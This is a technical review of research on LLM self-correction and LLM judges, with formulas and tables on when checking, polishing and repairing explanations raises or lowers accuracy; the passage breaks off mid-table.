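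*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges do better when they can read the reasoning behind an answer. Ten judges assessed answers to 500 questions from each of four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics. Each judge saw the answers first without the reasoning that had produced them, then with all of it. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, without writing any reasoning of its own.

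In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered factual questions and got only 23% right. Tu and colleagues report the judges' errors as shares of all answers. Converted into shares of the wrong and the right answers, the results for four judges are:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer alone | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
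|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted almost everything once it was shown the reasoning. Claude caught many more errors but also rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Some of those rejections may reflect uncertainty, since "uncertain" was the only alternative to being sure.

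Claude's overall agreement with the answer key still rose from 76% to 84%, because most of the answers were wrong. If 80% of the answers had been right, the same error rates would have lowered its agreement from 87% to 63%. A developer therefore can't pick a judge by overall accuracy without knowing how often the writer is right.

Easy questions can hide the problem. Qwen3-8B got 94% of its answers right on school arithmetic. When it judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75% to 95%, because it accepted 99% of them. On a set of harder questions with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 68% to 58%.

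Strong judges also accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, seeing the reasoning raised Claude's false acceptance rate on factual questions from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer. They did not test this directly, but the answers were the same in both conditions, so the reasoning must have caused the increase.

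In another experiment, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These statements don't make an answer less correct, but when they came at the beginning, GPT-4o accepted 18% of the answers, down from 49%, and Qwen3-8B accepted 61%, down from 91%. The effect was smaller when they came at the end. The judges were evidently responding to how smoothly the text read as well as to what it claimed.

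On a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 62% when it judged them in a separate call with its reasoning visible. When the separate call left out the reasoning, it accepted 54%. A fresh call to the same model may therefore achieve little if it includes the old reasoning. This supports the decision of Feng and colleagues to keep Aletheia's intermediate thinking away from its Verifier.

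The experiment covers only judges that reply immediately. Judges may resist persuasive reasoning better if they first write a critique, as DeepCritic does, or if they must answer the question themselves before reading any other answer.

### Is checking easier than writing?

People often find it easier to recognise a good solution than to produce one. If that also holds for models, a model should be able to improve on its own first attempt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* by having a model generate several answers to a question. An answer picked at random gave the model's score for generating, and the answer the model chose as best gave its score for discriminating.

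They tested this on 14 models, up to GPT-4-turbo, with tasks in mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. In all but two comparisons, the models' choices were not significantly better than random picks. GPT-4-turbo's score rose from 93.6% to 94.3% on school arithmetic, while Llama-2-70B-Chat's fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. Worked examples of how to choose did not help much.

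This is weaker evidence against self-checking than it may seem. Choosing among its own answers can help a model only if some are right and some are wrong, and GPT-4-turbo's arithmetic answers were seldom mixed in this way. The strongest models did tend to score slightly higher when they chose. Models in this test also had to compare answers, whereas in the two-step procedure they judge a single explanation.

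Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong options easier to spot. In arithmetic they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100, and in general knowledge they replaced them with answers to other questions. Choosing then worked better than before, and in general knowledge it beat generating by a large margin. So the advantage of checking depends on how easy the mistakes are to spot. A model's own mistakes are hard for it to spot because they are answers it already scored as plausible when generating them.

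Checking is easiest when the judge has a test that doesn't depend on the writer's reasoning. For example, it can substitute a proposed solution, such as x = 6, back into the equation, or look for a counterexample to a general claim. It can also compare the last line of an explanation with the stated answer, which needs no outside knowledge.

There may be no such shortcut for facts. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, a model says that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but the answer key lists 1957. In its reasoning, the model names a car, considers that some sources might give 1957, and settles on 1958. A judge can't tell from the text alone which year is right, so a judge that doesn't already know is in no better position than the writer.

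Proofs are also difficult to judge because a single gap is enough to reject one, but accepting one requires checking every step. Tu and colleagues argue that checking the steps can take more ability than judging the final answer, and they doubt that a model that can't assess the answer can reliably assess the reasoning.

Reasoning models have proved to be much better judges, as ProcessBench scores show. They have also become better writers, and their remaining mistakes are harder to find. The same judges did far worse on those mistakes. Newer judges may well beat the 2025 scores on OPV-Bench, but they will also have to check explanations from newer writers. Harder problems are still harder to check. Of the solutions that Aletheia's Verifier accepted, a larger share were wrong at PhD level than at olympiad level.

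## When does the procedure raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

Rewriting can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Whether accuracy rises depends on how often each happens and on how many right and wrong answers there were to begin with. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, put this into a formula for a model that reviews its own answers:

```
new accuracy = old accuracy × share of right answers kept
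             + (1 − old accuracy) × share of wrong answers fixed
```

They measured both shares for 11 models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama3-8B kept 91.7% of its right answers and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers, 96.8%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had few wrong answers to fix and fixed only 23.9% of them. Even if it had fixed 44.9% of them, as Llama3-8B did, it would have lost slightly more right answers than it gained.

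A review prompt that gets the model to fix more wrong answers also tends to make it keep fewer right ones. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama3-8B, using arithmetic, general knowledge and yes-or-no questions. On average, the model kept 91% of its right answers and fixed 29% of its wrong ones when asked the question again. It kept 96% and fixed 15% with a prompt that stressed confidence, and kept 68% and fixed 49% with a prompt to look for errors. By the formula, the three prompts would change the model's average accuracy from 65% to about 69%, 67% and 60%, respectively, so only the prompt to look for errors would lower it.

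### A formula for two branches

In the two-step procedure, both polishing and repair can damage a correct explanation, but only repair is meant to fix a wrong one. If polishing never fixes a wrong explanation, the new share of correct explanations is

```
a' = a[s(1 − e) + (1 − s)(1 − d)] + (1 − a)(1 − f)r
```

where

- a is the share of explanations that are correct at the start
- s is the share of correct explanations that the judge accepts
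- f is the judge's false acceptance rate
- r is the share of rejected wrong explanations that the repair fixes
- e is the share of accepted correct explanations that polishing damages
- d is the share of rejected correct explanations that the repair damages.

The assumption about polishing is reasonable because the prompt tells the model to keep the conclusion, though a model might occasionally drop a false sentence while rewording. The formula also works for answers, as long as "correct" means the same thing throughout. In all the experiments below, a response is counted as correct if its final answer is right, even if its explanation is false.

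Take some invented values: s = 0.9, f = 0.4, r = 0.5, d = 0.3 and e = 0.02. For 1,000 explanations, the results are:

| | 700 correct at the start | 950 correct at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then damaged by polishing | 13 | 17 |
| Correct, but rejected and damaged by repair | 21 | 29 |
| Wrong, then rejected and fixed | 90 | 15 |
| Wrong, but accepted and polished | 120 | 20 |
| Correct at the end | 756 | 919 |

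With the same judge and prompts, the procedure raises an initial accuracy of 0.70 to about 0.756 but lowers an initial accuracy of 0.95 to about 0.919. It breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 0.86. Even at 0.70, 12% of all explanations are wrong but get polished instead of repaired, and these make up about one in six of the polished explanations.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, derive the same expression for a program that keeps accepted answers unchanged, so that e is zero. Such a program raises accuracy only if

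```
(1 − f) / (1 − s)  >  a·d / ((1 − a)·r)
```

The left side is the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers divided by its rejection rate for right ones, which is 6 in the example. The right side is 1.4 when 70% of the answers start out right and 11.4 when 95% do, so the judge must be much better at telling wrong answers from right ones when the writer is more accurate.

A judge that catches more errors can still be worse by this test. When Tu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the writer's reasoning, it caught more errors but also rejected far more correct answers. Given Claude's error rates before and after it saw the reasoning, and the invented values for repair and polishing, the break-even point would fall from about 0.89 to 0.76.

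If the rates stay the same, repeatedly running every output through the procedure moves accuracy towards the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. In the example, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.756, then to 0.793, and never gets past 0.86. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a similar limit for the chance of answering a single question correctly. In practice, the rates may get worse. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that over repeated rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but recognised fewer of their right ones, and ended up breaking more answers than they fixed.

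### What gold answers contributed to early gains

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the gains in early, more encouraging reports of self-correction depended on gold answers. In those experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer and tried again, but the program stopped as soon as an answer matched the gold one, so the model never reviewed a right answer. In the formula, s is 1 while f and e are 0, so accuracy cannot fall.

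Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with the gold answers, then let the models decide whether to change an answer. CommonSenseQA is a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and questions | First answer (% right) | After review, with gold answers | After two rounds, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
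| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gain on CommonSenseQA shows how much information a gold answer reveals. Someone who knows that an option is wrong and guesses at random among the untried options will find the right one within two attempts half the time. Such guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

Without gold answers, accuracy fell in all four cases. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each set, so its drop on GSM8K was 13 questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and on both sets it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge their own reasoning well enough.

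A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look effective. The Self-Refine team reported that feedback raised the score on a writing task with set requirements from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback prompt gave clearer instructions than the first prompt. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

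Huang and colleagues' last objection was that a model that reviews its work writes several responses, so review should be compared with other methods that use the same number. One such method is *self-consistency*, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the program takes the most common answer. The researchers compared it with a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's answers to GSM8K problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% and self-consistency 88.2%.

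### The reply about prompts and temperature

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) attributes the losses in accuracy to two choices in the experiments, the temperature and a review prompt that told the model to "find problems". Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero, the model picks the most probable word, so chance is less likely to flip a verdict.

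In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers "field" to a question about where you can find a snake in tall grass. When prompted to find problems, it generates the criticism that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When prompted neutrally to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

At zero temperature, the average results on up to six sets of questions were:

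| Model | Before review (% right) | "Find problems" prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 89.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 56.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 74.76 |

The prompt clearly mattered, since three of the four models lost accuracy with the original wording and none did on average with the neutral wording. The evidence that temperature mattered is weaker, because Huang and colleagues had already used a temperature of zero for two of their models, and the accuracy of one of these, Llama-2, still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

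The gains from the neutral prompt are also small, at most 1.1 points on average, and require two extra model calls per question. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one more right answer in 1,221. When Liu and colleagues had the model give its first answers without a chain of thought, 75.35% were right. A review that gave its reasons before its verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same as a chain of thought without any review. The review may have helped only because it let the model reason before settling on an answer. Liu and colleagues themselves compare self-correction to chain-of-thought prompting.

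The reply rebuts the claim that self-correction has to do harm, but not the objection about compute, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the review with self-consistency at the same number of responses.

### Where a 2025 benchmark found gains

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of methods, some of which let the model use search or other tools. The researchers used about 100 questions from each of seven sets and averaged the results over several models. The methods raised accuracy by 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by 5.0 points on competition mathematics. They raised it by only 0.2 points on CommonSenseQA and lowered it by 1.4 points on GSM8K.

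This fits the formula, because the models had far more wrong answers to fix on GPQA. Their initial accuracy was 18.6% there, compared with 80.0% on CommonSenseQA and 86.5% on GSM8K. But 18.6% is suspiciously low, because GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues kept the options, something other than lack of knowledge lowered the initial score, such as answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Some of the apparent corrections could then have fixed only the format.

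The group also measured the shares of answers kept and fixed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method they tested, Chain-of-Verification, reviews an answer through a set of checking questions. On GPQA, it fixed 31.6% of wrong answers and made 8.1% of right ones wrong. It did better on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, where the shares were 52.1% and 6.7%. But Claude's initial accuracy was 32% on GPQA and 88% on HotpotQA, so the formula gives a rise to 51% on GPQA and almost no change on HotpotQA.

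The baseline closest to Chain-of-Verification in tokens used (words or pieces of words) was a plain chain of thought. On 150 competition problems, the plain chain of thought used about 1,800 tokens per problem and got 69.5% right, while Chain-of-Verification used about 2,000 and got 75.0%. Chain-of-Verification solved eight more problems with 12% more text, which is worthwhile if the gain holds up on a larger sample. Tie and colleagues did not include self-consistency as a baseline, so it is unclear whether voting would have done as well.

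DeepSeek-V3, which had some of the highest initial scores, barely improved. Tie and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason already check their work before they give a first answer.

### Corrections made while writing

To see whether models correct themselves without a review prompt, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in their work. The experiment had four steps:

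1. A model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution.
2. Another model inserts an error, for example by moving a decimal point or turning a multiplication into a division.
3. The first model continues from the altered text as if it had written all of it.
4. A grader with the gold answer checks the result.

In one case, the planted error changed an overtime rate from 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then noticed that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and restarted that step.

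On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, got 96.4% right without planted errors and 89.3% with them. Llama 3.3 fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8%. QwQ, another reasoning model, scored 66.4% when it continued its own altered text and 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Its checking seems to depend partly on the style of the text it continues.

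These rates may be lower for natural mistakes because, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, another model's planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. Still, the results help explain why review adds little for strong reasoning models. If a model catches most of its errors as it writes, those left in its finished explanation are mainly ones it has already missed.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed only 16.7% of its errors on review, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. Fixing 16.7% of the DeepSeek model's errors raises its accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the review makes no correct answers wrong. The Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors, far fewer than it fixed, so a program that repairs only the answers the judge rejects could have fixed at most 10.1% of them.

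### Tasks with an easy check

Strong models can still gain a lot when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that required setting variables to true or false so that every condition held. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. One review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 60.7% to 82.9%. Haiku corrected about 73% of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong.

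On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but made 38% of its right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The difference seems to come mainly from the task, though Stav and colleagues also used slightly different review prompts for the two tasks. They did not test whether answering again and voting would have helped as much.

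Science questions rarely come with such a check. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test on materials science, five models without extended reasoning worsened 342 answers and improved 233. When a right answer became wrong, the main cause in about 70% of cases was a critique that reported a nonexistent fault. As the formula predicts, the loss was larger on easy questions (2.6%), where most answers were already right, than on hard ones (1.1%).

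### Refining compared with resampling

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for self-correction over resampling. The method combines the two. A model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, takes each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then a vote is held over the eight final answers. The baseline is a vote over eight solutions without the extra rounds.

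On 500 competition problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got 29.4% right with voting and 58.0% with refinement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model trained for mathematics, got 79.0% with voting and 81.6% with refinement. Averaged over five sets of problems, refinement was more accurate than voting for all four models tested, by 4.5 to 12.5 percentage points.

But voting and refinement both start with eight solutions, and refinement then adds 96 model calls. Bilal and colleagues say they did not compare the methods at equal compute. If eight solutions take eight times as much computation as one, their figures roughly imply that refinement used about 6 times as much computation as voting with the mathematics model and 34 times as much with the small model. With equal computation, voting would have used about 48 solutions for the mathematics model and 270 for the small one.

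Bilal and colleagues argue that more samples would add little, because they mostly repeat the same lines of reasoning. That may be right, but voting can still help without new lines of reasoning if extra samples make the right answer the most common one. They also report accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but this doesn't show what voting would achieve with the same amount of computation.

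Most of the gain came from repeated rewriting, not the critique. When Bilal and colleagues had the small model correct its solutions without a critique, it still reached 55.6% on the 500 problems. Rewriting therefore accounted for about 26 of the 29 points, and the critique added 2.4.

An example in the paper shows that rewriting can matter more than the critique. In the problem's triangle, sides AB and BC are equal, so the angles at A and C must be equal. In the second round, the correction wrongly gives the angles at B and C as equal. Bilal and colleagues present this as the valid repair, and the third-round critique lists no errors. The fourth rewrite gives the right pair, although no critique had flagged the mistake. The answer is 28° throughout, so these changes don't affect the accuracy score.

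Voting can lower accuracy. On one set of competition problems, the small model got 25.0% right with a single answer at zero temperature but only 17.5% with a vote over eight. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in small models in *When Self-Consistency Hurts* and calculated that an ideal rule for when to vote would score 9% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than voting every time, with less than a third of the computation. No real program has such a rule, but the result means a method can beat constant voting simply because voting did harm.

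Some measured gains may come from putting an answer in a readable format rather than correcting it. If a model works out the right number but reaches its length limit before writing a final answer, the scoring program marks it wrong. If the review then produces the same number in the expected place, the program counts a repair. Chen and colleagues separated such cases from real changes of answer, mostly in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Where many first answers were unreadable, changes in format affected accuracy more than changes in content. Fixing the prompts so that fewer reviews ran out of space could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain.

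To test the explanation, they took the models' existing reasoning and forced a readable answer out of it. In the median case, this removed 71% of the effect they had attributed to format. They also ran five tests on two much larger models, where reviews appeared to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 points. When they counted only questions with a readable answer both before and after the review, the net gain was zero in all five tests, though they caution that these tests had less statistical power.

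## What does polishing a correct explanation add, and what can it spoil?

Polishing by design doesn't change the answer, so it can't raise accuracy. Its only benefit is a more useful explanation, and any claim it adds could be false.

### Filling in steps, adding facts and rewording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from physics. A moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Immediately afterwards, do the carts have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or momentum? The answer is velocity, and a short, correct explanation would be, "The carts stick together, so they move as one."

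A model can polish this by filling in missing steps: "The carts stick together, so they have the same speed and direction, which is what velocity means. Momentum and kinetic energy also depend on mass, and the masses differ." The new claims follow from the question and textbook definitions, so a judge can check them without looking anything up.

Polishing can also add supporting facts, such as "If the first cart was moving at 4 metres per second, both carts move at 3 afterwards." This is true because the total momentum stays the same, but the argument works without it. A false fact would read just as smoothly. When Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short, confident explanation for this question, it described velocity as a quantity "that is conserved in collisions". That is wrong, because momentum is what is conserved, and the first cart slows down.

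Adding a true fact can still spoil an explanation's reasoning. A longer explanation from GPT-3.5 correctly included that total momentum stays the same, but gave this as the reason the carts must have the same velocity. Carts that bounce apart also conserve momentum, and their velocities differ. These carts have the same velocity because they stick together, which the short version already mentioned.

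Rewording should not change any claims, but it can change how certain they sound. Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 its own explanation and told it to rewrite the text as if it were very sure. The new version included "I am confident in this answer" and "it is clear that", but no new evidence.

### Deriving a step instead of defending it

If a polishing prompt supplies the answer and requests an explanation, the model can miss that the answer is incomplete. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with the equation √((x − 1)²) = 2 and the proposed answer x = 3. A model that explains this answer can substitute 3 for x, get 2 and stop. Every line is true, but the question requires all solutions, and −1 is also one. A model that starts from the equation gets |x − 1| = 2, so x − 1 is 2 or −2, which gives both solutions.

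Yu and colleagues built their method around this difference:

1. A large model, the teacher, writes a proposed answer and a few brief steps.
2. For each step, a separate call to the teacher receives the problem, the proposed answer and all the brief steps, but none of the other expansions.
3. The prompt tells the teacher to derive the step from the problem first and only then compare the result with the proposed solution. It also requires checks for missing cases and for conditions such as sign restrictions.
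4. If the teacher finds an error or omission, it proposes a correction.
5. The expanded steps go together into one solution. Yu and colleagues discard solutions with unresolved contradictions.

No judge decides beforehand whether the brief solution is correct, so the same prompt can polish or repair.

Yu and colleagues tested the method by training two small models on the expanded solutions and measuring their accuracy on new problems. They used two teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The table shows averages over the four pairs of teacher and small model.

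| Training text | Competition maths (MATH-500) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 20.0% |
| Teacher's explanation of an answer | 64.0% | 88.1% | 82.6% | 23.1% |
| Teacher's chain of thought | 66.0% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 24.7% |
| Stepwise-Querying | 69.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 29.3% |

Stepwise-Querying beat answer explanations in all 16 comparisons, by 2.8 to 8.5 percentage points. It also had the best score in 14 of 16 comparisons with three published methods. But an ordinary chain of thought accounts for nearly half of its average lead over answer explanations. The rest could come from the instruction to derive each step, the extra calls or the screening, since the experiment doesn't separate them. The scores don't measure how many omissions the teacher found.

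*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on its own reasoning towards a given answer sharply lowered its accuracy. By varying the prompt, the researchers traced the harm to the instruction to justify the answer rather than to the answer's presence in the prompt. The polishing prompt in the spoon example has the same weakness, because it tells the model that the explanation is correct and that it must keep the answer, without allowing it to report a missing case.

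Yu and colleagues also tested whether more detail would help. They gave small models one step of a problem at a time, along with an explanation with its conclusion removed, and counted how often the models completed the step correctly. Stepwise explanations usually worked better than the matching parts of a single chain of thought. On school arithmetic, splitting the steps again brought almost no further improvement. They suggest that the finer detail may be redundant.

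### Better explanations, but by whose standard?

In *GIER*, Dewri had models look for gaps in their own explanations. The prompt describes possible shortcomings, such as incomplete coverage of the evidence, but not how to fix them. In each of five rounds, the model scores its latest response from 0 to 10 on every shortcoming, explains the scores and revises the response. Every response goes through this, whether or not it was correct.

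Dewri used 100 examples from each of three tasks. The models had to judge scientific claims using abstracts, find the sentences in privacy policies that answer a question, and decide whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4.1's results were:

| Task and measure | Plain prompt | Shortcomings described in first prompt | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science: sets of evidence covered | 63% | 74% | 85% |
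| Science: right verdicts | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Privacy: relevant sentences found | 44% | 45% | 66% |
| Privacy: selected sentences that were relevant | 68% | 68% | 53% |
| Privacy: right decisions on whether the policy answers the question | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| Inference: human reasons matched | 62% | 75% | 71% |
| Inference: right labels | 57% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations of scientific claims improved without losing accuracy, but half of the gain came from the better first prompt. On the inference task, all of the gain came from that prompt. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to Self-Refine.

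None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant, so Dewri reports that the method doesn't reduce accuracy on any task. But with only 100 examples, the tests could easily miss a real loss of a few points. On the privacy task, all four models tested became less accurate over the five rounds, by 1 to 8 points. GPT-4.1 wrongly treated 21 of the 50 unanswerable questions as answerable at first, and 33 after revision. Dewri attributes this to the ambiguity of privacy policies, but the instructions probably contributed too, since removing the description of incomplete coverage sometimes made decisions more accurate. That description may lead a model to include things that don't belong in order to leave nothing out.

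No outside readers rated the explanations. For science and privacy, a program compared the model's selections with reference evidence. For inference, GPT-4.1 split the explanations into separate reasons, and another model matched them with human reasons. A reason could count as a match even if it contradicted the human one, so this score measures whether the model raised the same point, not whether it was right about it.

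Dewri also read explanations for 45 science cases with at least three relevant sentences. Of these, 24 just listed the sentences, while 21 connected them, for example by stating what a result implied. These connections appeared mainly during revision and are the best evidence that GIER fills in missing steps. But the share of each explanation's text that matched the abstract fell in three of the four models, including from 48% to 36% in GPT-4o mini. Dewri suspects that paraphrasing caused the drop. Unsupported additions would also lower the share, and someone would have to check the new sentences to distinguish them from paraphrases.

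### What length does to readers

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. In their main experiment on this, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Each length had versions that sounded unsure, somewhat sure and sure.

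Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident after reading short explanations than bare statements, and more confident still after long ones. The observed difference between long and short explanations was 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the difference was not reliable. The researchers conclude that people were using length as a shallow cue.

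The participants were mostly not experts, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The long explanations were also not polished versions of text that a judge had accepted. If they had been, some of the extra confidence would have been deserved. The danger is that polishing also lengthens the wrong explanations that the judge accepts.

Studies disagree about whether seeing an explanation makes people more confident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such effect on confidence. People rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.7 to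 5.8 out of 7, whether an AI system explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave school leavers hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and measured which answers they accepted. Without an explanation, people accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With an explanation that argued for the answer, they accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. That is harsher than their figures support, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 67.7% of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, 46.9%. Each version had only 25 readers, so the smaller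 differences could be chance.

Rewording can also help readers if it conveys how uncertain the model is. Steyvers and colleagues had models rewrite explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or very sure, and kept only the ratings where the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. For GPT-3.5, people's score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.68 in these cases, compared with 0.59 for the original explanations. A polishing step that removes "probably" to make the text read better would lose this information.

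### What fuller reasoning does to other models

Detail can also sway a judge that checks the polished text. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. The challenge contained the other model's full reasoning, that reasoning with half of its sentences cut, or only its answer.

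| Challenge | Right answers abandoned for wrong ones | Wrong answers replaced by right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |

Compared with the answer alone, fuller reasoning corrected another 34.7% of the models' wrong answers but turned another 28.8% of the right ones wrong. A separate judge rated the reasoning in successful challenges as better on average, so the models did respond to quality. But neither length nor quality was necessary, since the blunt claim "The answer should be C" changed 84.5% of answers, more than any reasoned challenge.

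The models distinguished right from wrong best when they compared both responses side by side, with no one challenging them in conversation. A program could compare the original and polished explanations the same way.

### When to expand, and what to forbid

Expanding an explanation is most useful to readers who need the missing steps and know enough to check them. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who thought they could solve a problem given time, 61% of judgements were right with a one-sided explanation and 47% without one. Among those who could not solve it, 51% were right with one and 47% without. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because a reader who can't follow the added steps has to take them on trust. The short explanation is safer for such a reader, or for a program that only needs the answer.

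Each claim that polishing adds also raises the risk of introducing an error. The earlier example assumed that polishing damages 2% of the correct explanations it receives. If polishing adds five claims to each explanation, and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, the damage rate is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. When 950 of the 1,000 explanations start out correct, the judge accepts 855 of them, and polishing then damages about 42 instead of 17.

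A safer prompt, though an untested one, might be:

> Derive each missing step from the question, then compare it with the explanation. Add only steps the conclusion needs. Do not add facts, figures or examples that are not in the question, the explanation or the attached sources. Do not make any claim sound more or less certain. If a step does not follow, or the explanation misses a case, write RECHECK and say why.

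If the model replies RECHECK, the explanation goes back to the judge, so the model doesn't have to defend an answer it has found incomplete. The judge should also see every successful polish next to the original, with the new claims marked, and check each claim separately. If any claim fails, the program can return the original explanation, which the judge has already accepted.

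## What extra context makes a repair work?

When a judge rejects an explanation, the repair step needs something the first attempt lacked. This can be new information, such as a document or a measurement, or the location of the faulty sentence. Tyen and colleagues found that models could often correct a mistake when given its location. A gold answer would be a stronger hint than either, but it isn't available when the model is in use.

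### Why rereading can repeat the mistake

A model that rereads its claim about the metal spoon cooling overnight draws on the same knowledge as before, so the claim will probably look right again.

The old explanation can also hinder a repair, because the model reuses parts of it. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. Each version retried image questions it had answered wrongly, either with or without its earlier reasoning in the prompt.

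| Version of Qwen3-VL | Errors corrected, old reasoning visible | Errors corrected, old reasoning left out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 34.7% | 52.9% |
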